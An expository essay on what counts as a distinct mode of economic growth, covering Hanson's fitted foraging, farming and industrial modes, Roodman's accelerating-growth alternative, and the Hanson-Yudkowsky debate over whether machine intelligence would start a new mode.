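# What Counts as a Distinct Mode of Economic Growth

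## What a growth mode is

A growth mode is a long period in which one underlying process keeps the whole economy growing at a roughly steady rate. Accounts that use the idea divide human history into a few such periods (foraging, farming and industry), with the economy growing far faster in each than in the one before. Historians used this three-part division well before the economist Robin Hanson fitted it to numbers in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Later writers adopt or criticize his version.

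Defining a growth mode is difficult because the definition has to include farming and industry but exclude fire, writing and printing. Each of those three changed how people lived, but none begins a new period in Hanson's scheme.

### Steady growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in equal periods of time. An economy that produces 100 units this year and grows by 3 percent a year will produce 103 next year and about 106.1 the year after. It will reach 200 after a little more than 23 years and 400 after about 47, so the second doubling takes as long as the first, although it adds twice as much. The time each doubling takes is called the doubling time. For a yearly growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which for small rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage.

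Now suppose an invention raises this economy's output by a tenth overnight and changes nothing else. The economy jumps about three years ahead of its old path and stays there, but it still doubles every 23 years, so its growth mode has not changed.

Growth in the economy as a whole is growth in world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) put world product at about 50 trillion dollars at the time. According to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out to about 3.7 percent a year.

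### Why population can stand in for output

Direct estimates of world product go back only a century or two. For earlier times, economists use population as a proxy for output, relying on the theory that poor farming and foraging societies were Malthusian. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs any extra output, so output per head stays near subsistence.

Economists usually write the mechanism as four equations, which appear in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of births and deaths in Germany between 1730 and 1870. Without the random shocks they are:

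- wage: *w* = α − β*p*
- births: *b* = c₁ + γ*w*
- deaths: *d* = c₂ − δ*w*
- next period's population: *p* + *b* − *d*

Here *w* and *p* are the logarithms of the wage and of population, and α is the level of technology. The wage falls as population rises because more people work the same land. Higher wages raise the birth rate and lower the death rate. Population stops changing when births equal deaths. The wage is then (c₂ − c₁)/(γ + δ), which does not depend on α. A better plough raises α and the wage, but births then exceed deaths, and population grows until the wage returns to its original level. If technology keeps improving by a small, steady amount, the wage settles slightly above that level and population grows at a steady rate. A Malthusian economy can therefore grow exponentially for thousands of years while the typical person gets no richer.

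Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Better technology and more productive land went with denser populations, but had no significant effect on living standards. The results don't rule out a small effect on living standards, and income estimates for that period are rough, but the overall pattern is what the theory predicts.

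This allows a single series to run from the Stone Age to the present. Hanson uses estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long built largely from population figures, and expresses world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence. In the last century or two wealth has grown faster than population, so for that period the series has to follow output itself.

### Hanson's list of modes

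The forager figure can be checked by hand. In Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, the population rises from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans over roughly two million years. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each took a little under a quarter of a million years. The values in the table are from Hanson's fit of a sum of exponential curves to the whole series. The yearly rates are converted from his doubling times.

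| What grows | Doubling time | Growth per year | Began to dominate | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 0.000002% | 550 million BC | about 16 |
| Foragers' world product | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC | 8.7 |
| Farmers' world product | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Industrial world product | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 | more than 6.3 by 2000 |

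Hanson's argument relies on the size of the steps between growth modes, so it matters little that his exact figures vary across his writings (the farming economy doubles every 860, 900 or 1,000 years). Farming grew roughly 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry roughly 60 times as fast as farming. He also stresses that the transitions were short compared with the doubling times that preceded them. The move to farming took a few millennia, after an era in which the economy doubled every quarter of a million years, and the move to industry took a few centuries, after one in which it doubled about every 900 years.

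The first row, included for reference, combines two trends in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Hanson concedes that brain size "isn't directly comparable", since it is not obviously a kind of world product. He includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, so brain growth was the relevant process before any economy existed.

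The table omits a fourth term in Hanson's fit for world product, which had a doubling time of 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903. It grew about 15 times as fast as farming, so it would count as a mode if speed were the only criterion. Hanson doesn't count it because he found it hard to interpret and took it for a by-product of the method, which needs an additional curve to reproduce a slow changeover. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends on a view about what was happening in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which can't be drawn from the growth figures alone.

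### Changes within a mode and changes of mode

In *The Growth Groove Game*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes steady growth within a mode to two opposing tendencies that roughly cancel. Innovators use up the best-looking ideas early, which slows growth, while a larger and more capable economy explores more ideas, which speeds it up. A mode therefore needs a constant supply of innovations just to maintain its growth rate, and an invention can matter enormously without visibly changing that rate. His IEEE Spectrum article gives the example of world product between 1950 and 2003, which grew relatively steadily, with no particular technology having much visible effect on the growth rate.

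He therefore distinguishes most changes, which belong to a mode and help sustain it, from the very few that replace it. Those few make later improvements accumulate faster, though their immediate benefit can be slight. Early farmers, he wrote in a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, were not much better at gathering food than their immediate ancestors; they were "mainly just better at getting better faster". He calls this kind of improvement, in how people try out and spread other innovations, a meta-innovation.

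In Hanson's view, a fast-growing part of the economy starts a new growth mode only in the rare case where it keeps its pace after becoming most of the economy. He observes that some process is always growing faster than the economy around it, and that such processes almost always slow down as the size of the economy begins to limit them. By 2000, computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades, but the economy as a whole had not sped up comparably.

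The distinction is harder to apply to actual history. *The Growth Groove Game* opens with two dozen candidates for what made humanity so powerful, among them fire, language, writing, printing, cities and patents. Hanson allows that all of them can sound plausible, and asks readers to pick the few that started growth modes. His condition is that a feature must have become important at the time growth changed.

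Writing is a weak candidate under this rule. It came far too late to explain the first humans. The earliest known writing also dates from well after farming began, so writing could have launched farming only if much older examples remain undiscovered. To credit writing with industry, one would have to explain why it had little effect on the growth rate for several thousand years and then a large effect after some threshold around 1800. Printing reached Europe in the fifteenth century, so an explanation based on it would also need a threshold, though with a shorter delay.

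The rule is less decisive than it looks, because thresholds do exist. In Hanson's discussion of farming, settled life and dense population would be natural explanations for faster growth, but some foragers at rich fisheries were already fairly settled and dense, so this explanation would also need a threshold. He suspects instead that domesticated plants and animals were the key, since a better seed could open up whole new territories, but he says these are guesses. Language is hard to classify for a different reason. It may have helped early humans copy each other's behaviour, which Hanson considers a possible start of the forager mode, but he cannot tell whether language was necessary. Economists have modelled the move to cities as a transition between two kinds of exponential growth, but Hanson finds no separate mode there in his fit.

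By 2022 he had a partial answer, in an Overcoming Bias post titled *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* He lists sex, language, writing and electronic computing among the apparent great meta-innovations that did not seem to change the growth rate at the time. He writes that they were plausibly "important enabling factors" but insufficient on their own. But if a new mode needs several precursors and one last step, calling the last step the cause is partly a matter of convention, like crediting a fire to the match and not the dry wood.

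### Five criteria and what depends on them

Writers on growth and on evolution offer five different marks of a new mode, sometimes several at once:

1. The growth rate of the whole economy jumps and stays at its new level.
2. A new feedback loop appears, meaning a circuit in which more output yields more of the inputs that produce output.
3. People, or whatever does the innovating, acquire a new way of producing innovations.
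4. Existing innovations spread to new users much faster than before.
5. Information passes from one generation or individual to the next in a new way.

The five criteria classify familiar cases differently, so the number of modes depends on which one is used. Language and writing are both new ways of passing on information, so there is a strong case for counting them as modes under the fifth criterion, but according to Hanson neither made the growth rate jump. Hanson's own count varies with what he treats as growth. He counts three modes for the human economy, four with animal brains included, and "perhaps five" in the IEEE Spectrum article, where he adds, with much hesitation, an era for the expansion of the universe.

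There may also be no distinct growth modes. Roodman fits one accelerating curve to world product since 10,000 BCE. In his equation, leaving aside shocks and depreciation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power he estimates at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by almost 1.5, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. This kind of accelerating growth is called hyperbolic. Plotted on suitable scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as what Roodman calls "gentle undulations" around a straight line, rather than as separate modes. The best evidence against this view is recent, and Roodman reports it himself: output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, which is not what one would expect if growth kept accelerating. The older data are too thin to settle the question.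 In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says the truth could be a mixture of accelerating growth and distinct modes.

Whether and when to expect another mode also depends on which past modes are on the list. In 2008 Hanson counted nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. If modes last similar numbers of doublings, the next one was already overdue. Including animal brains, which had sixteen doublings, moves the expected date to around 2075. The predicted speed of the next mode is just as sensitive to the list. A step of the same size as the last two, 60-fold to 250-fold, would cut the present doubling time of 15 years to between three months and three weeks. Jason Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, starts from the same three ages but describes their growth rates only by rough order of magnitude.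 He expects a fourth to bring double-digit annual growth, with a doubling time still measured in years. Karnofsky's caution applies to both forecasts. He sees no very strong reasons to think that modes follow any pattern in timing or speed, and two past transitions are very few to generalise from.

Crawford's best candidate for the cause of a fourth age is AI. Hanson's in 2008 was machine intelligence, meaning computers that can do most important mental tasks as well as people. Hanson has since become less sure, for a reason that depends on which criterion defines a growth mode. In a 2022 post, he traces all the earlier speedups to better ways of spreading innovations, whereas the fast growth he had predicted from machine minds would come mainly from other sources.

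## Grouping past accelerations by resemblance or by cause

Since the five criteria give different lists of growth modes, anyone using one needs a reason to group past events that way. In 2008 Hanson argued about such reasons with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints most of the exchange. Their immediate subject was whether a single AI program might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. He attributed much of the difference to the abstractions each of them relied on.

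### The argument from past transitions

Hanson had made his case that June in a post titled *Outside View of Singularity*, where "singularity" means a transition to a faster growth mode. The outside view is a forecasting method that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described in 1993. The forecaster sets aside the details of the case at hand and uses the statistics of similar past cases. This works well on ordinary tasks. Yudkowsky recounts one experiment in his 2010 post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

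Hanson's argument has four steps:

1. People who forecast from the details of a case make errors that pile up, yet they prefer to forecast that way.
2. The rare transitions from one growth mode to the next, with animal brains counted among them, form a class.
3. The next great speedup will belong to the same class.
4. The statistics of the class therefore apply to it. The changeover should take a few years at most, and should leave an economy that doubles every week to month.

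He also observed that the gains to early adopters seemed to have shrunk with each transition, so he expected the next one to bring only moderate inequality and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world. He warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception.

The argument depends on whether the next speedup belongs in the same class as the earlier ones. Hanson defended including it in a November post called *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. An abstraction ignores some details to emphasize others, and which details matter depends on the purpose. The energy of a hammer blow depends on the hammer's length and the mass of its head, whereas a hammer's merit as a wall decoration depends on its texture and colour. A hammer and a mask with similar texture and colour are therefore alike for a decorator but not for a carpenter. Hanson claimed that humans, farming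 and industry are likewise "relevantly similar" in the terms that economists use to study innovation and growth, however different they are in other respects.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2008) replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis ...". Putting things in one category leads people to expect them to behave alike. Once self-improving AI is in the category, Hanson's forecast follows with hardly any further argument, so a reader who doubts the forecast should doubt the category too.

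Yudkowsky then distinguished two ways of drawing a category's boundary. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from his resemblance to other people, who die when they drink it. Or one can predict it from his biochemistry, because coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. Someone who has never seen a poisoning could still make the second prediction. The two methods agree about Socrates, but they would disagree about a creature that looked human and had different nerve chemistry.

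Yudkowsky also argued that knowledge of causes shapes the groupings that people think they make by resemblance. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but is awkward to pack. People can see this by imagining packing the kit, but then they are thinking about what causes the difficulty.

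The contrast is less sharp than the Socrates example suggests. The biochemist has never seen this particular death, but has seen many organic molecules and expects these to behave like the others. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in June in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic. Engineers could plan a Moon landing with no earlier landing to copy, because their screws and parts behaved as they had on other occasions. So both methods rely on resemblance, one between whole events and the other between components. Hanson likewise wrote in a comment on the 2010 post that the two views lie on a continuum, and that the important question is how well grounded the abstractions are.

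Hanson's main defence in 2008 was also that his abstractions came from the literature on economic growth and had been tested by thousands of researchers over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. In his later post *Vet Abstractions*, he makes the same complaint about discussions of AI risk in general and recommends checking an abstraction's claims against examples.

The defence covers only part of Hanson's argument. Growth economists have tested components of it, such as how output responds to labour, machinery and accumulated practice. Those tests don't show that the moves to farming and to industry were the same kind of event, or that a third such event will resemble them. Hanson wasn't certain of this either. When asked, he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

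### When the causes behind a curve change

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a conflict between the outside view and the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve abandoned that goal to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasting the effect of a new policy requires modeling what the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

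Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Suppose that computers double in speed every 18 months while their designers think at a constant speed, and that the designers then start running on the computers themselves. The first doubling takes 18 months. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. However many doublings follow, the total stays under 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't offer this as a forecast, and he expects physical limits to intervene. He infers only that progress should speed up when the researchers do. Extending the old 18-month trend would miss this speedup, because the trend depended on how fast human engineers think.

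Hanson's series is open to the same criticism, since foragers, farmers and industrial firms did not produce growth in the same way. But the causes of growth have already changed at least twice, and each time the growth rate rose by a large factor, so Hanson can reply that the pattern might survive another change. However, this reply rests on only two steps, one four times as large as the other. Yudkowsky asked in 2008 why the transitions had been similar and whether the same causes were still operating. Without answers to those questions, it is hard to say whether the two steps are evidence of a rule.

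Forecasting from causes also has a drawback, since it often gives a direction without a number. Yudkowsky was confident that engineers who thought a million times faster would make faster progress, but he would not predict a doubling time or even the shape of the curve. He thought Hanson claimed more with his figures than anyone could know. He also conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that there is "a great deal of room for things to go wrong" with quantities nobody can observe directly.

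### Four tests for a criterion

The complaints on each side suggest what a useful criterion for a growth mode must do:

1. It must pick out the accepted cases. Hanson's advice, in a 2008 post called *Test Near, Apply Far*, was to insist that an abstraction prove its value on familiar ground before anyone applies it to unfamiliar ground. Here the familiar ground is farming and industry, along with the less well documented start of foraging.
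2. It must exclude large innovations that left growth unchanged. Without this requirement, "important invention" would be a perfectly good criterion. Hanson thought that tools often improve one another in bursts, but that no more than three such bursts in all of history had substantially changed world growth rates.
3. Observers must be able to check it before they know the outcome.
4. It must support prediction, so that knowing that an event meets the criterion gives some reason to expect one result over another.

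The third requirement responds to what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the group of past events that suits its forecast. He would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life, and Hanson compares it to farming. An online commenter called taw preferred to group it with prophecies of a new world, all of which had failed. People would say afterwards that it had been like the origin of life if an AI suddenly overtook everyone, like farming if the whole economy sped up, or like a failed prophecy if nothing happened. None of these groupings helps anyone who has to decide beforehand. The dialogue with Plato makes the same point. If one philosopher compares death to sleep and another compares it to a candle burning out, they have no way to test which comparison is right, though they could examine a dying body to settle a disagreement about what happens inside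 it.

A criterion can satisfy some of these requirements and fail others. Take the rule that a new mode begins when people build tools that help them improve those same tools. Hanson tested it on Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and an early form of the web. An observer at that demonstration could have checked that the rule applied and used it to make a definite prediction of very rapid improvement. Engelbart instead lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson explained that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison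 with self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because he thought the Engelbart team's output fed back into its own abilities much more weakly. He may be right, but then the criterion needs a threshold for the strength of this feedback, and that strength must be measurable in advance.

Testing for a lasting rise in the growth rate of world product has the opposite strengths. The test necessarily selects farming and industry and leaves out writing, because Hanson built his list from growth rates. It is much less useful while a change is happening, since an observer in 1800 could not have known whether any speedup then under way would last.

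Under a narrower rule, a mode begins when people domesticate plants and animals. This rule is easy to check early and excludes both printing and Engelbart's work. It also excludes industry, so it covers only the transition to farming and can't help us identify another.

Yudkowsky ranks changes by how deeply they alter the process that produces designs, and his ranking also deliberately leaves out the accepted cases. He would compare self-improving AI only to the origin of life and to the point at which human designers took over from natural selection. Farming, in his view, "sets too low a standard". This is a reasonable position for someone asking about the greatest breaks in the history of life, but the question about growth modes is a different one. Someone who adopts his position can't also use the growth rates of farming and industry as evidence about what comes next.

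### How finely to describe a mechanism

Three of the five criteria call for something new: a new feedback loop, a new way of producing innovations or a new way of passing on information. Whether a mechanism counts as new depends on how finely one describes it. A steam engine described as a machine that burns coal to drive a piston had no counterpart on a medieval farm, so it could mark the start of a new mode. But it is also a way of getting work done without human muscle, as oxen and watermills were, and under that description it is another innovation within an old mode.

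This problem of grain recurs in the 2008 exchange. Yudkowsky said that nobody could have predicted the origin of life from its resemblance to any earlier event. He added that, at a lower level of description, patterns had already been giving rise to other patterns, as when stars led to planets, and that the novelty was a pattern that led back to itself. Machine intelligence can likewise be old or new depending on the level of description. A program that rewrites its own source code has no precedent among farmers or factory owners. But a commenter on the 2010 post objected that people routinely extend their intelligence with machines, so design by machines is mostly a faster version of something already under way. Another commenter, replying to *Whence Your Abstractions?*, said that Yudkowsky's central concept, the "optimization process", was just as broad as Hanson's "singularity".

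Grouping by cause has this problem as much as grouping by resemblance does. Yudkowsky's case for rapid self-improvement relied on separating ordinary innovations from those that improve the process of innovating. Hanson replied that the argument depended crucially on which innovations went into which group. He wanted to compare the distinction with the one growth economists draw between changes that raise the growth rate and changes that don't.

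Past cases show that a description of a growth mode can be too broad or too specific. One broad enough to cover watermills and Engelbart's tools will include too much, while one that mentions coal or wheat will exclude either farming or industry. Anyone proposing a criterion should therefore settle its wording on past cases and apply it unchanged to the next one. Loosening it to make machine intelligence look familiar, or tightening it to make machine intelligence look unprecedented, would build the conclusion into the category, as Yudkowsky accused Hanson of doing.

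Even with the wording settled this way, many descriptions will fit the two or three accepted cases equally well but imply different futures. One reason to prefer a description is that its components can be studied elsewhere, just as coniine's effect on nerves can be studied without another death like Socrates's. Economists can measure how research effort affects productivity, or how quickly an invention spreads, in many separate industries and countries, which gives them far more evidence about such mechanisms than the two or three changes of growth mode could.

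## A lasting jump in the growth rate

The simplest criterion for a growth mode uses only the record of world product. A new mode begins when the growth rate of the whole economy rises by a large factor and then stays near its new level. Applying this criterion doesn't require knowing what farmers or factory owners did differently, so there is no need to decide how finely to describe a mechanism. It does require deciding how large the rise must be and how long it must last, and having figures good enough to show both.

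### Why size and persistence both matter

Suppose an economy that usually grows by 3 percent a year grows by 6 percent for ten years and then goes back to 3. Over that decade its output rises by 79 percent instead of 34, which leaves it a third larger than it would otherwise have been. From then on it stays about ten years ahead of its old path, with the same doubling time as before. Economists call this one-time gain a level effect, to distinguish it from a growth effect, which is a lasting change in the growth rate.

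Some growth effects are too small to count as a distinct mode. An economy that moves permanently from 3 to 3.5 percent growth overtakes the one that had the fast decade after about 60 years, and the gap keeps widening. But its doubling time falls only from 23 years to 20, which is too small a change to mark a new era in human history.

An observer in 1800 could not tell whether a speedup would last, and later observers have had the same difficulty. Elwell (2001), in *The U.S. Long-Term Growth Rate*, a briefing for the US Congress, described a strong acceleration in the American economy since 1995 and asked whether it was the beginning of a new era. The acceleration did not permanently raise the growth rate. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, later described growth in output per head in the leading economies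 as constant over the past 150 years.

The economists Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik turned the same two requirements into an explicit filter for individual countries. In a growth acceleration, the growth rate must reach a set level, exceed the country's earlier rate by a set margin and stay high for several years. Output must also pass its previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Such episodes can matter a great deal, and *Trillions Gained and Lost* (Pritchett, Sen and colleagues, 2013) set out to estimate their magnitude. The filter picks out good spells within the industrial era, many of them in poor countries catching up with rich ones, rather than new growth modes. It should find, for example, a decade of growth at 6 percent instead of 3. Unlike the growth-mode literature, it has thresholds fixed in advance, so two people applying it to the same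 figures get the same list.

The nearest equivalent for the world economy is Davidson's definition of explosive growth as growth in world product of more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, about nine times as fast as at 3 percent. The move from farming to industry in Hanson's list shortened the doubling time 57-fold. A jump of that size from 3 percent would make world product double every five months and grow more than fivefold in a year. Growth could therefore rise well past 30 percent a year and still be a much smaller jump than those that define Hanson's modes.

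Persistence is better measured in doublings of the economy than in years, because fast modes are short. Foraging and farming each lasted between seven and nine doublings. At 30 percent growth a year, seven doublings take about 18 years and make the economy 128 times larger. A decade at 6 percent covers less than one doubling. Counting doublings applies the same standard to slow and fast eras, but it means that a mode could begin and end within a single working life.

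### Hanson's two fits

Hanson fitted his curves to 54 estimates of world product between 2 million BC and 2000 AD. Most came from De Long, who had assumed a simple relation between how fast a population grows and how much each person produces. For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had relied on forty-year-old guesses from a single source. Hanson replaced those with two newer population estimates from research on human origins, about ten thousand people at 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

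The evidence for a steady forager mode is thin. Together with the usual figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the new estimates imply that population doubled about every 220,000 years at first and about every 250,000 years later. That is consistent with one constant rate, but three points could hide long stalls and bursts, and could suggest the wrong number of modes. A mailing-list message titled *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* preserves the table from an earlier draft, which had two modes before farming, one with population doubling every 1.4 million years and the other every 130,000 years. With the newer estimates, Hanson needed only one.

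His simpler model adds several exponential curves together. Two such curves could represent an economy with an old sector and a new sector, each growing at its own constant rate without affecting the other. The growth rate of the total is then the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share. Suppose the old sector doubles every 860 years and the new one every 15. While the new sector is 1 percent of the economy, total growth is about 0.13 percent a year, only slightly above the old sector's 0.08 percent. When the sectors are the same size, total growth is about 2.4 percent, and it approaches 4.7 percent as the old sector's share becomes negligible.

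The two growth rates fix the speed of this changeover, and with these rates the new sector's share must go from 10 to 90 percent in just under a century. The historical change was slower, so a sum of three curves, one each for foraging, farming and industry, fits visibly worse. Adding a fourth curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, reduced the average error to 1.8 percent.

Hanson's other model lets the data set the speed of each changeover. It combines the curves with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

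C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a is a number fitted separately for each transition. With a = 1 the formula is an ordinary sum. As a grows very large, the result approaches whichever of x and y is bigger, so the economy switches at once when the new mode overtakes the old. As a falls towards zero, the length of the changeover grows without limit. The economy's growth rate is still an average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. The time this weight takes to go from 10 to 90 percent is about 4.4 / (a × the difference between the two growth rates).

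In economic terms, a value of the power a above 1 means that the modes substitute for each other, and a value below 1 means that they complement each other. Hanson found the estimates plausible on that reading. Farming and foraging competed for the same land and labour, which would make the transition sharp. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn supplied better farming technology, so that transition would be gradual. The table below compares the two models, with changeover times calculated from the formula above.

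| Mode | Doubling time, four-curve sum | Doubling time, CES | Began to dominate, CES | Power a | Changeover, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Uninterpreted | 58 years | absent | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 AD | 0.094 | about 430 years |

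With three curves, the CES model has an average error of 1.7 percent. Both models have eight adjustable numbers, and the CES version's total squared error is only 8.5 percent lower than the other's. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison is weaker evidence for growth modes than it seems, because a hyperbola has only about three adjustable numbers, and a curve with eight should follow the data more closely even if history contained no modes.

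### The extra term and the missing speedup

The fitted models give different numbers of modes. The 58-year curve, which Hanson set aside as a by-product of the method, raised world product by more than three doublings, so it could count as a mode by size as well as by speed. If the CES model is right, Hanson was right to set it aside, because the curve is an artefact of adding sectors that in reality helped each other. But the evidence for the CES model over the sum is only that its average error is a tenth of a percentage point lower, so the decision to count three human modes rests mostly on what historians already believed.

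The CES model avoids the 58-year curve, but in it industry doubles every 6.3 years. That is nearly 12 percent growth a year, and world product has never sustained anything close to it. Hanson explains the gap by saying that the world is in the middle of a long transition. In the model, the changeover lasts from the early 1800s to the 2230s, and the industrial part of the economy overtakes the old part only in 2020. He noticed that this is hard to take literally, because most of the twentieth-century economy outside farming would then belong to the "old" mode.

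The two models can be tested against later data. Hanson's CES parameters imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, with the growth rate still rising, and the four-curve sum implies about 2.4-fold. According to Roodman, world product doubled. His series is not the one Hanson used, and 19 years is a short period, so the shortfall doesn't refute either model, but it does count against the idea that growth was still climbing towards 12 percent a year.

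Hanson had run a similar test by fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth over the next century. World product grew 37-fold. The four-curve sum predicted 35-fold. The CES model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the crossover around 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. He concluded that timing is harder to estimate than speed.

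Roodman objects that a sum of exponential curves beginning 2 million years ago implies that every later mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors but was too small to notice. Halving the industrial curve every 15 years back to that date takes more than 130,000 halvings, which leaves an amount with no physical meaning. Hanson's paper offers a possible answer, that a mode might be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. The curves would then describe each mode only after it became possible, and the fit would not show what made it possible.

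### What the fits imply about the next jump

Hanson forecasts the size and timing of the next transition from those of past transitions, so his forecasts depend heavily on which model is used to estimate the past ones.

The four-curve sum gives a next doubling time of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years. The longest comes from the step between the 58-year and 15-year curves, where the growth rate rose only fourfold. Doubling every four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The CES model, which has no 58-year curve, gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks across all three samples. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from leaving out that curve.

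Hanson's published range narrowed accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. A later passage, quoted by the economics website Econlib (2004), gives seven to sixteen days, within about 70 years. Hanson is more cautious in the abstract of the final version of his paper, from December 2000, where he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

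The forecasts of timing vary even more. Based on the numbers of doublings in earlier human modes, the four-curve sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, and the CES model gives 1976 or 1996. Both CES dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. A commenter on Overcoming Bias complained that forecasting a change "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since hardly anyone making it will live to see whether it was right.

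There would also be little warning. Hanson worked through a case in which the economy moves to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, as gradually as it moved to industry, and the change first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year the growth rate is 6 percent above the old rate, for example 3.2 percent instead of 3 percent. A year earlier, it is less than 0.4 percent above the old rate, a difference too small to detect. By 2047, if nothing limits growth, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from 2 million BC to 2040.

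He suggested looking inside the economy for earlier signs. If a new mode starts as a small sector that already grows at the future rate, something in the old economy should have been doubling at that rate long before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals is one candidate. It has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. He called this evidence weak. Such evidence is also easier to find in hindsight, since most fast-growing processes never come to dominate the economy.

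### Continuous acceleration

The alternative to a series of modes is that growth has been speeding up all along. In its simplest form, the growth rate of output Y is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and the economy is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling is quicker than the one before, by the same proportion every time, and so the times add up to a finite total. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B, all future doublings together take a little over three times as long as the next one, after which output is infinite.

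The infinity is not meant literally. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures and dated the end to Friday, 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The idea behind the curve, that larger economies may generate more of whatever causes growth, survived the forecast. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used the same De Long series as Hanson and found the same approach to a singularity.

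Distinct growth modes and a smooth acceleration can fit the same long-run trend. In Hanson's CES fit, the economy doubled 8.9 times during foraging, after which the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. The economy then doubled 7.6 times during farming, after which the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. A smooth curve through those steps would have B between 0.89 and 0.95, which is higher than Roodman's 0.55 and lower than the 1.22 that the economist Michael Kremer estimated from population in 1993. The two accounts differ on what happened between the steps. If there were modes, growth should have been roughly as fast in 3000 BC as in 1000 AD, whereas under continuous acceleration it should have been distinctly slower in 3000 BC.

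Earlier fits to the smooth curve did not properly account for chance. Roodman's main contribution is a model in which random shocks enter at every moment, so that a plague or an early invention shifts the whole later path. He estimated the model from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to 2019. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, he shows twenty simulated histories. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one of them, but still hasn't by 5000 AD in others. The actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

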